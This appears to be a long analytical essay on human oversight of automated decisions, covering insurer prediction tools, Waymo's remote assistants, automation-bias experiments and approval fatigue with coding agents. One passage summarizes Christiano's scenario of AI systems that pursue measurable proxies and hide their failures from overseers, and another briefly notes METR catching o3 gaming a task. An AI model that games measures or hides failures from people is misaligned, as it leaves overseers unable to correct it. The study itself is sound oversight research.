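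UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that anyone used nH Predict to refuse care. It says about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, are allowed to approve coverage but not to deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who the company says apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. The company describes nH Predict as an aid for planning a patient's return home, such as arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.

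Even by the company's account, the tool has some influence on who loses coverage and when. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, though the company says they choose the schedule using their own clinical judgment. At a review, a coordinator can refer the case to a physician, and coverage can then end. An early review date does not decide the outcome, but it may bring the case to a physician sooner. The physician's independence would protect the patient only if the physician assesses the case afresh.

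The Senate report found that UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for all requests hardly changed. For nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The report found no sign that patients had become healthier. These figures are suggestive, but they do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. They count refusals to admit patients to a facility, while the central dispute is about ending stays early, and UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the tool did not decide admissions. The company was also introducing other automation in the same years. The staff called the data troubling regardless of whether software or human discretion was responsible.

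The claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" is much weaker. As Potter explains, it comes from the share of challenged refusals that were later reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we could infer almost nothing about the other 9,980, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the complaint takes it from a study of a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That is still a poor record, but it covers the whole industry rather than one tool.

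The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided what nH Predict did. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so he accepted that later payment could not repair the harm to patients who had gone without care. For them, the intervention window closed while the appeal was still running. Under Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

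### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The Senate report also describes a case where the choice of objective is unusually visible. CVS, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, tested a model that predicted whether to approve hospital and nursing admissions. One version had the aim "Maximize Approvals". CVS found that this version threatened profits because it approved too many requests that CVS thought should be denied. The company called these "Mistake" approvals, and they were ten times as common for care after a hospital stay as for acute hospital admissions.

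A model's output is a mistake only when compared with an answer that someone has chosen as correct. For CVS, the correct answer was the decision the company would have made, and it had a large financial interest in that decision. In an internal presentation in 2019, the company calculated that refusing requests for inpatient care had saved it more than $660 million in the previous year. A doctor who reviewed the same admissions for medical need might have found that some of the model's "mistakes" were correct and some of the company's earlier refusals were wrong. The same model would then have had different accuracy figures.

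Money also affected how many cases went through the process. In 2022 CVS considered requiring advance approval for fewer services, but put the plan aside because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

UnitedHealthcare was testing a model that sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send to a person. The model weighed how often reviewers had previously refused the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the labour that an automatic approval would save. Staff who worked with the model handled cases faster and refused more of them. According to the company's minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, in which case the model improved the reviews. But refusals would also have risen if the model pushed reviewers towards refusal and made it easier to find a reason for each one. Independent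 doctors could have checked which explanation was right by reviewing a sample of the files without knowing the outcome. The Senate staff recommended stronger rules because reviewers may feel pressure to go along with even a tool that only approves requests.

### What a person can contest

Tribunal members could overturn a Robodebt debt by pointing to one step, the averaging. A patient with a projected stay of 16.6 days has no such step to point to, because the figure comes from a comparison with a very large number of other people. The patient could object that those people were not much like them, but would need to know who those people were to show it. The complaint alleges that naviHealth staff refused requests for nH Predict reports, saying the information was proprietary. Patients can appeal to an outside reviewer, who may restore their coverage, but the method stays in place for everybody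 else.

Learned models differ from rules only in degree. Some learned models are short enough to print on a card, and officials can conceal a simple rule, as they did with averaging. But a written rule at least gives an outsider something definite to look for, while publishing the millions of numbers inside a large learned model would help few of the people the model affects.

The District Court's *Order* (2026) separates the choices around the model, which people can contest, from the model itself. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. It does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which the judge did not consider relevant to a contract dispute.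 That limit seems sensible for such a dispute, because evidence that managers punished coordinators for departing from the estimate would show that the estimate governed their work, however the software had calculated it. But someone would need the data to find out whether the estimates were systematically too low for, say, patients who live alone.

### Where prediction beats judgment

The nurse or doctor would not necessarily have predicted better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

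A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, and it can draw on far more past cases than one doctor will ever see. These advantages matter most when the outcome is easy to record, arrives soon and is what people care about. Whether a patient returns to hospital within a month comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but whether a patient "needed" another week of care does not, because nobody records need directly.

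The studies compare predictions, but a decision requires more than a prediction. An accurate estimate that similar patients usually leave after 16 days is not enough to decide whether an insurer should stop paying on day 17. If stays vary widely, a large share of patients will need longer, and a cut-off at the estimate would end payment too early for them even though the estimate was right. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a planning aid, which would be a good use of such a tool if staff were free to treat the number as an average.

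### When the measures hide the problem

In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extends the worry about proxies to society as a whole. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to advance measurable goals faster than the goals people actually have.

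People notice that a proxy has failed by looking at other information, but that information can become a target too. Christiano's example is a police force that aims to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer. It can do this by preventing crime, or by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures, which also removes the evidence that would have alerted people to the problem. Christiano accepts that for a while people will spot such failures and improve the measures. He thinks the systems will eventually become too complex for unaided human reasoning, so correcting them will also require automated systems, which will pursue measurable goals of their own. There may then never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

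Appeals against insurance refusals show how the first part could work on a small scale. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases that might lead to an appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, which would be good for patients. But an insurer could also reduce appeals by refusing the people who are least likely to complain. Appeals would fall either way, so nobody could tell from their number which method the insurer had used. There is no evidence that UnitedHealthcare chose whom to refuse in this way.

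One objection is that Christiano underrates the measures that an optimizing system cannot influence. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the flaw in the health-risk score by comparing it with patients' illnesses, which the score had not been built to predict. METR caught o3 by examining its actions as well as its results. Senate staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of company documents. Institutions have also long coped with distorted targets, and Christiano concedes that the early stages of his story would look much like corporate lobbying or the ordinary difficulty of controlling people who act on one's behalf.

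The objection is a good answer for systems that people can still examine from outside, but it is less reassuring in the long term, because each of those checks took skilled people, time and access that the system's owner might have refused. Christiano's forecast depends on such checks failing to keep up, and he offers no timescale or measurement for testing it. His argument still gives a reason to keep some measures away from the optimizer. For example, an insurer could phone a random sample of patients a month after they leave care, without using the answers to train the model or set anyone's bonus.

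## Why human work behind automation goes unseen until it fails

Before Robodebt, when a compliance officer telephoned an employer and found an innocent explanation for a mismatch, the call took time and recovered no money, so the accounts showed it only as a cost. What such calls had prevented became clear only after DHS stopped making them. Four separate causes keep this kind of work out of sight: official descriptions leave it out, automation can hide a growing fault, prevented errors leave no record, and organizations may have reasons not to disclose how much they depend on people.

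### Work that the description leaves out

In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss asked why some work does not count as work. Sometimes nobody notices the worker, as with a domestic servant whose employers talk as if the room were empty. Hospital nurses were in plain view, but much of what they did to keep a patient's care on course never reached the formal records. Strauss called this *articulation work*, which means getting things back on track when something unexpected happens. A process chart shows the planned steps, so it has no obvious place for people who handle departures from them. The Dutch grants officers who telephoned students and estimated shopkeepers' incomes were doing articulation work.

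Automation makes human work harder to see. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers leave operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody planned as a job and that probably nobody has described as one.

Canada's first federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025, is a recent example. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so most entries describe software that an official has to use, check or overrule. The entries focus on technical capabilities and efficiency and rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognize a failure. Many don't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classifying documents, where some mistakes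 are inevitable.

One entry covers SSAName3, a search tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but the entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. A traveller who reads the entry cannot tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or has to act on it.

The form probably explains part of this. The fields that Das and colleagues list include a system's name, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor. A department could fill in all of them accurately without mentioning who catches the mistakes. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they examined the register and not the offices. The officers who use SSAName3 may have excellent training, but an outsider can't tell from the register.

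### Faults that automation hides

Bainbridge also described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so the trend does not become apparent until it is beyond control.

A controller might keep the water in a tank at two metres by letting in more whenever the level drops. Suppose a pipe starts to leak, and every hour the leak grows by one litre a minute. If the controller can add up to ten extra litres a minute, it can hold the level for about ten hours before the water begins to fall. An operator who watches only the level sees no change until the spare capacity has gone, while one who watches the inlet valve sees it open wider every hour and has most of the day to look for the leak.

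Donald Norman's *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine lost power in 1985, pulling the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. Norman blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation, because he thought a human co-pilot at the controls would have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

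The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the captain, who was preoccupied with the engine and did not monitor his instruments properly. Both explanations can be right, because a captain busy with a failing engine especially needs some signal of how hard the autopilot is working.

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should monitor what they control for unusual movements and "should fail obviously". The second part is difficult to apply to an aircraft, because passengers would rather have an autopilot that keeps compensating as long as it can. The autopilot can do this if it also displays how much it is compensating.

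People can hide a fault in the same way. If clerks correct a program's errors before anyone else sees them, the program's results look steady even as the errors become more common. The number of corrections corresponds to the inlet valve, and managers who look only at finished cases won't see it rise.

### Errors that never happen

An organization can count the wages of people who prevent accidents, but it cannot count the accidents. This makes the work look like an easy saving, and the first results of a cut may seem to confirm it. Suppose a team prevents one serious accident every two years on average, and its employer disbands it. If such accidents happen independently and at random, the chance that the next year passes without one is

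e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

The manager who made the cut can probably report lower costs and no harm after a year. The chance of two years without harm is still about 37%.

Keeping a log of what people did helps only partly. If someone correctly tells a driverless car that the vehicle ahead is a school bus, the log shows that the car received an answer to its question and waited, but nobody knows whether a child would have stepped into the road. A company could estimate the effect of such answers by replaying recorded questions in a simulator and checking what the car would have done without them. That takes money and effort, and an organization that regards human oversight as a cost has little reason to pay for the simulations.

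### What Waymo's assistants do

Remote human assistants help driverless vehicles in unusual situations, such as an odd road closure. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likens its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight for its whole journey. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. A car sends a question, an available assistant answers, and the car's software decides whether to use the answer.

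This is closer to case review than to supervision. Nobody is watching until the car sends a request, so an assistant is unlikely to catch a mistake that the car has not detected.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, said their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the car resolves most of the problems it reports before an assistant answers. A specialist team in the US deals with collisions, police and towing. The NTSB recorded that after a Waymo car hit a school pupil in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

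The ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles isn't enough to judge whether there are too few assistants. If cars rarely need help and each answer takes seconds, 70 people could be more than enough, but problems start when many cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. As a precaution from the early days of the service, the cars also sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

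Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that its fleet had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

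Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 that evening and resumed it the next day. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

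A small calculation shows how a team that normally copes can fall so far behind. Waymo has not published how fast the requests arrived, so the figures are invented. Suppose that 70 assistants each need one minute per request, which lets them clear 70 a minute. If 100 arrive every minute for half an hour, then

(100 − 70) × 30 = 900 requests waiting

900 ÷ 70 ≈ 13 minutes of work

Less than five minutes into the surge, the waiting time for a new request passes two minutes. Clearing the backlog takes thirteen minutes at best, if no more requests arrive. If 50 a minute keep coming, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need 45 minutes to clear it.

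If requests had arrived at a steady 65 a minute, the same team would have kept up, and no passenger would have noticed how close it was to its limit. The assistants were the spare capacity, as in the earlier tank example. Waymo says that asking for confirmation had worked well in smaller outages, but it would have learned little from them about how the arrangement would cope with a larger one.

The real team may have been faster or slower than the invented one. Exchanges that take seconds would raise its capacity, but assistants can answer only the types of request they are certified for, which would lower it. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies may also sort and assign requests badly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one car before answering the next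 car's request would help. Smith presents this explanation as speculation, and Waymo has confirmed only the backlog.

Waymo's first remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively and request human help less often. By March 2026 it had also changed how its operations team responds to outages and improved its ability to add staff during a major incident, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It did not tell the city how many people it had added.

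Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. He is right that the company let requests for help exceed what people could answer, but the software also contributed, because it generated the requests. Making the cars ask less often shortens the queue but removes a human check, so it is worthwhile only if the cars seldom needed the answers. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they seldom did, though Waymo has not published how many of those crossings followed a confirmation.

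Waymo now seems more willing to stop early. In November 2026, several of its cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused the service (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*). Five days later, it paused the service again because of approaching storms (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*).

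### What the companies would not disclose

Waymo published the count of 7,000 successful crossings within three days of the blackout but took much longer to release the number of long stops. At a CPUC conference in January, a Waymo representative again attributed the delays to the spike in requests, but the company would not give the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It called the figure a trade secret. Mason (2026), the judge in the case, ordered any company that objected to answering in public to file a redacted version and send the full answers to the regulator under seal. Waymo later included the count of 1,593 stops in its public filing.

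In February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their vehicles call on remote assistants. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In their letters, Nuro mentioned security and privacy, and May Mobility argued that the numbers would mislead people because companies count these sessions differently. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote sessions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%, but did not disclose the number of sessions. Its assistants may be helping less often than before, or just as often with other problems.

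May Mobility is right that a check for litter on the back seat and a suggested route around a crash should not count as the same thing. But a regulator can solve this by defining what to count, as the CPUC did when it set a two-minute threshold for a stop.

Waymo's reasons are harder to reconcile with each other. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding the system's performance, but also that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into the company's engineering progress. If competitors could learn that much from the data, regulators could presumably learn something from it too.

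The companies mainly reply that assistants advise and do not drive. The software controls the vehicle throughout and can reject a suggestion. Aurora adds that if no assistant responds, its truck should still be able to manoeuvre safely, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla is a partial exception, since its operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph when everything else has failed.

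This corrects the idea that a person in a distant office steers the car, and it explains why a slow reply need not cause a crash. It leaves open how much the vehicles depend on people, because advice can decide what a car does. If a robotaxi at a dark junction cannot proceed until an assistant answers, the assistant is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, whatever the job title.

### When the person becomes visible

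On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. These facts are preliminary and come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

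As Markey's office argues, the case is a good reason to doubt that the software will reject dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both concerns apply more to Waymo's overseas staff than to this assistant, who was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would also make little difference because the car was standing still.

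The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen after such a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the person, whose work others first notice when they are looking for someone to blame.

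The NTSB had not yet determined a cause when a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026), two days after the agency published its preliminary account. The agency was still investigating the incident, along with other cases in which Waymo cars had passed school buses in Austin. A month before the incident, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

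The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The assistant controlled the answer and got it wrong. But someone at Waymo had designed a system in which one mistaken "No" was enough to send a correctly stopped car past a bus with its stop arms out, and the headline omits that decision. Waymo also penalizes the individual first, by withdrawing an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requiring retraining. That may be sensible, but it does not help the next assistant who gets the same question about a bus that is hard to see.

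### Who needs to see the work

Invisibility is not always a fault. A passenger can ride safely without knowing who answered the car's requests for help, just as most people use tap water without thinking about pumping stations. Star and Karen Ruhleder, in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), observed that people usually notice infrastructure when it breaks, such as when a bridge washes out or the power fails. They also pointed out that what counts as infrastructure depends on the person, since a cook takes for granted the same water supply that a city planner has to think about.

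Making work visible can also harm the people who do it by opening the way to surveillance, as Star and Strauss warned. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts, and Waymo measures how often its assistants are right and how long they take. Handling time is a proxy subject to Goodhart's law, since an assistant can shorten it by looking less carefully. There is no evidence that this happened in Austin.

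Managers need to see the work much more than passengers do. Waymo's managers had detailed figures on requests by city and time of day, which they used to plan staffing. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had also spent several days at one of the company's assistance centres in 2025. According to McNamara, the audit examined training and daily operations and confirmed that the assistants were not driving remotely. He does not mention any test of what would happen if requests exceeded the team's capacity. Access to the work was not enough to reveal the weakness, because someone also had to ask about a large surge. A simulated blackout drill could have revealed it without using any cars on the road.

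Regulators need the same information, though they do not always have to publish it. When companies answer under seal, as in Mason's order, officials can compare them without giving their figures to competitors. This secrecy is much less worrying than a company refusing to tell anyone, provided the regulator has the staff to use the information. Koopman goes further, arguing in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the blackout regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake.

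However, the sealed answers would not have helped San Francisco's emergency services. Robotaxis are regulated by the state rather than the city, but the city's dispatchers had to find out where the cars were and when they would move. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo still declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. Dispatchers need live information about blocked streets and a person who answers the phone, not the company's trade secrets. A 2024 California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

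## People reviewing individual decisions

The DWP official who checks a flagged advance and the Waymo assistant who answers a query from a car both review individual cases. Researchers test how well reviewers catch a system's mistakes by giving them advice containing deliberate errors. In several experiments, even experienced professionals accepted a large share of the errors. Reviewers have done better when they knew something about the case that the software had not taken into account.

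### One case on the screen

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment from summer 2023 in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan. The job applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and recruiters earned more if they hired someone who had solved more sums. Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

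A recruiter who has the generic AI first states which characteristics matter to her. The researchers then tell her that the AI takes gender and nationality into account, so relying on it may lead her to discriminate. After that, she sees 12 pairs of applicants, one pair at a time.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' example, applicant A is a German man aged 18 to 34 and applicant B is an Italian woman aged 35 to 54. A mark beside each fact shows its effect on the applicant's grade. "Male" has two pluses and "Female" two minuses, while "German" has a plus and "Italian" a minus. Both applicants have a high income and a low interview score, which are marked identically for both, and education has no effect on either grade. The overall grades, a plus for A and a minus for B, appear at the bottom, along with a button to hire each applicant.

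Apart from age, only gender or nationality separates the two grades, and the recruiter can see this without technical knowledge. But the advice appears in the same table as the facts, so she cannot compare A and B before learning which one the AI prefers. Overriding the AI takes one click but may cost her money. She earns about 17 cents for each sum that the person she hires got right, so if A solved ten more sums than B, choosing B costs her €1.72. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and their review did not prevent the discrimination.

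Reviewers in an office usually face two further costs, time and paperwork. Suppose a reviewer has 100 cases in a seven-hour day and needs four minutes to read each one properly. An override takes another 15 minutes, because she has to write down her reasons and get a supervisor's agreement. If five of the cases need an override (all these figures are invented), the work takes

100 × 4 + 5 × 15 = 475 minutes

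and she has 420. She can make up the difference by approving 19 cases after a one-minute glance, or by letting four of the five errors through. Review turns into routine approval at this point, without anyone having decided that it should, because approving is the one response that is always quick. The pressure is stronger if managers also discipline people for overrides, as the complaint about nH Predict alleges.

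### Automation bias

Even with enough time, people tend to follow a machine's advice, or do nothing when it gives none, despite other available evidence. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. A *commission error* is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software suggested it. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared.

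In the founding experiment, from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect and some without. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They made errors of omission, missing events the aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, following its recommendations when they were wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the result: people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the aid was present.

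People who review individual decisions are more prone to commission errors because each case comes with a recommendation. Omission errors are more of a problem for people who watch a system for hours, waiting for an alarm.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

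| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images for which the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could see the mammograms throughout, so they did not lack evidence.

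Training in the weaknesses of AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

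The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from physicians losing good advice in three cases rather than being misled by bad advice. Another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, did have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice there greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. It also notes that people defer more to the software when its answer is harder to check.

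These experiments plant far more errors than a working system should produce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to any particular office. They could be too high or too low, because a real reviewer has more at stake than a volunteer but also sees many more correct answers in a row.

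### Where reviewers did catch faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

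The call workers had heard what the caller said, and a serious allegation is a clear reason to doubt a low score. The radiologists had only the image, and neighbouring points on a scale of suspicion can be hard to tell apart. The call workers also did this work every day and were deciding about real children.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites several studies in which judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations. In one study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it predicted those judges' decisions better but the weaker judges' decisions worse, which suggests that the better judges were using relevant facts the algorithm lacked.

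People who often override a system don't necessarily catch its errors, though. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen that the same review describes, people who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but less accurate ones than the score alone, so they must have rejected or only partly followed a good deal of correct advice.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments, which helps explain the mixed results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. Combining them helped when people were at least as good as the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system can therefore make its decisions worse, unless the reviewer has separate knowledge of the case and can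 tell when to use it.

### Who benefits from an override

Reviewers who can override a system can act on their own biases, even if the organization set up the review to protect people from a biased machine. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones. The fair AI, which was designed to leave nationality out, reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode its suggestions to suit their own preferences.

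Sentencing in Virginia shows the same pattern in real courts. Judges there see a risk score and may depart from the recommendation. *Man and machine* cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which found that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from it. Lumbroso (2026) notes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that the rules did not ensure that judges recorded their reasons in a form others could assess. Any one departure could therefore look reasonable, and the racial pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together.

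A biased system can also create a disparity that reviewers would not have produced on their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 occupations, with simulated AI advice. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). *BiasLab* (2026) reports that when the AI favoured one group, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

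A right to override does not reliably make decisions fairer. An organization can see how its reviewers use overrides by comparing override rates for different groups, if it records the machine's advice, the final decision and the reason for any difference. Reviewers also need to know what the organization wants from them. In interviews after Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants asked for better guidance on when to override, and said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

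### AI agents that ask permission

Software developers now review individual decisions dozens or hundreds of times a day. A coding agent writes and changes programs by itself, but it may stop to ask the developer for approval before it runs a command, opens a file or connects to the internet.

Most of these requests are harmless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of them. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom cannot explain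 that rate.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is an example of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

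Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was comparing human review with an automatic check that it wanted to make the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. But people with more at stake do not necessarily look more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For most types of action, these 65 approved without close review more often than the others did.

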